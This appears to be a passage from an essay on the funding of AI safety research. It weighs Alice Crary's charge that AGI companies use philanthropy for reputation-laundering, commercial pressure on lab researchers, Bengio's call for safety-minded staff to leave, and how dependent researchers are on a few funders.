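This testimony comes from very few people and concerns one company, and what they describe has not always been true there. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure. But the mechanism is specific enough to check by comparing the projects that staff proposed with the papers that came out. The companies have those records but little reason to release them.

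In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) describes the AGI companies' philanthropy as "reputation-laundering on an unprecedented scale", with longtermism as its main ideological instrument. Her charge is about what donors gain, so it could be true even if every researcher freely chose what to work on. Jeffrey Epstein's press releases about Goertzel's work are a documented small-scale case. For the AI companies, the evidence would have to show that regulators or the public treated them more leniently because of the safety research they support.

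Crary also objects that effective altruists treat giving as a strategic investment, which favours projects with calculable results over deeper social change. The objection applies much better to charities that distribute malaria nets than to AI safety. Open Philanthropy kept increasing its grants to MIRI even though its own reviewers could not determine how valuable the research was.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Measured by the share of funding that comes from the largest funder, employees are as dependent as anyone can be, since one company normally pays their whole salary. Leaving frees them from the pressure to adapt to their employer, but the remaining staff will on average be less worried about safety. Which effect matters more depends on whether safety-minded employees change what their employers do, and outsiders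 have little way of knowing that.

Those who leave must also find someone else to pay them. A doctoral student in computer science earns roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer, and the nonprofits that pay better get much of their money from the same few donors.
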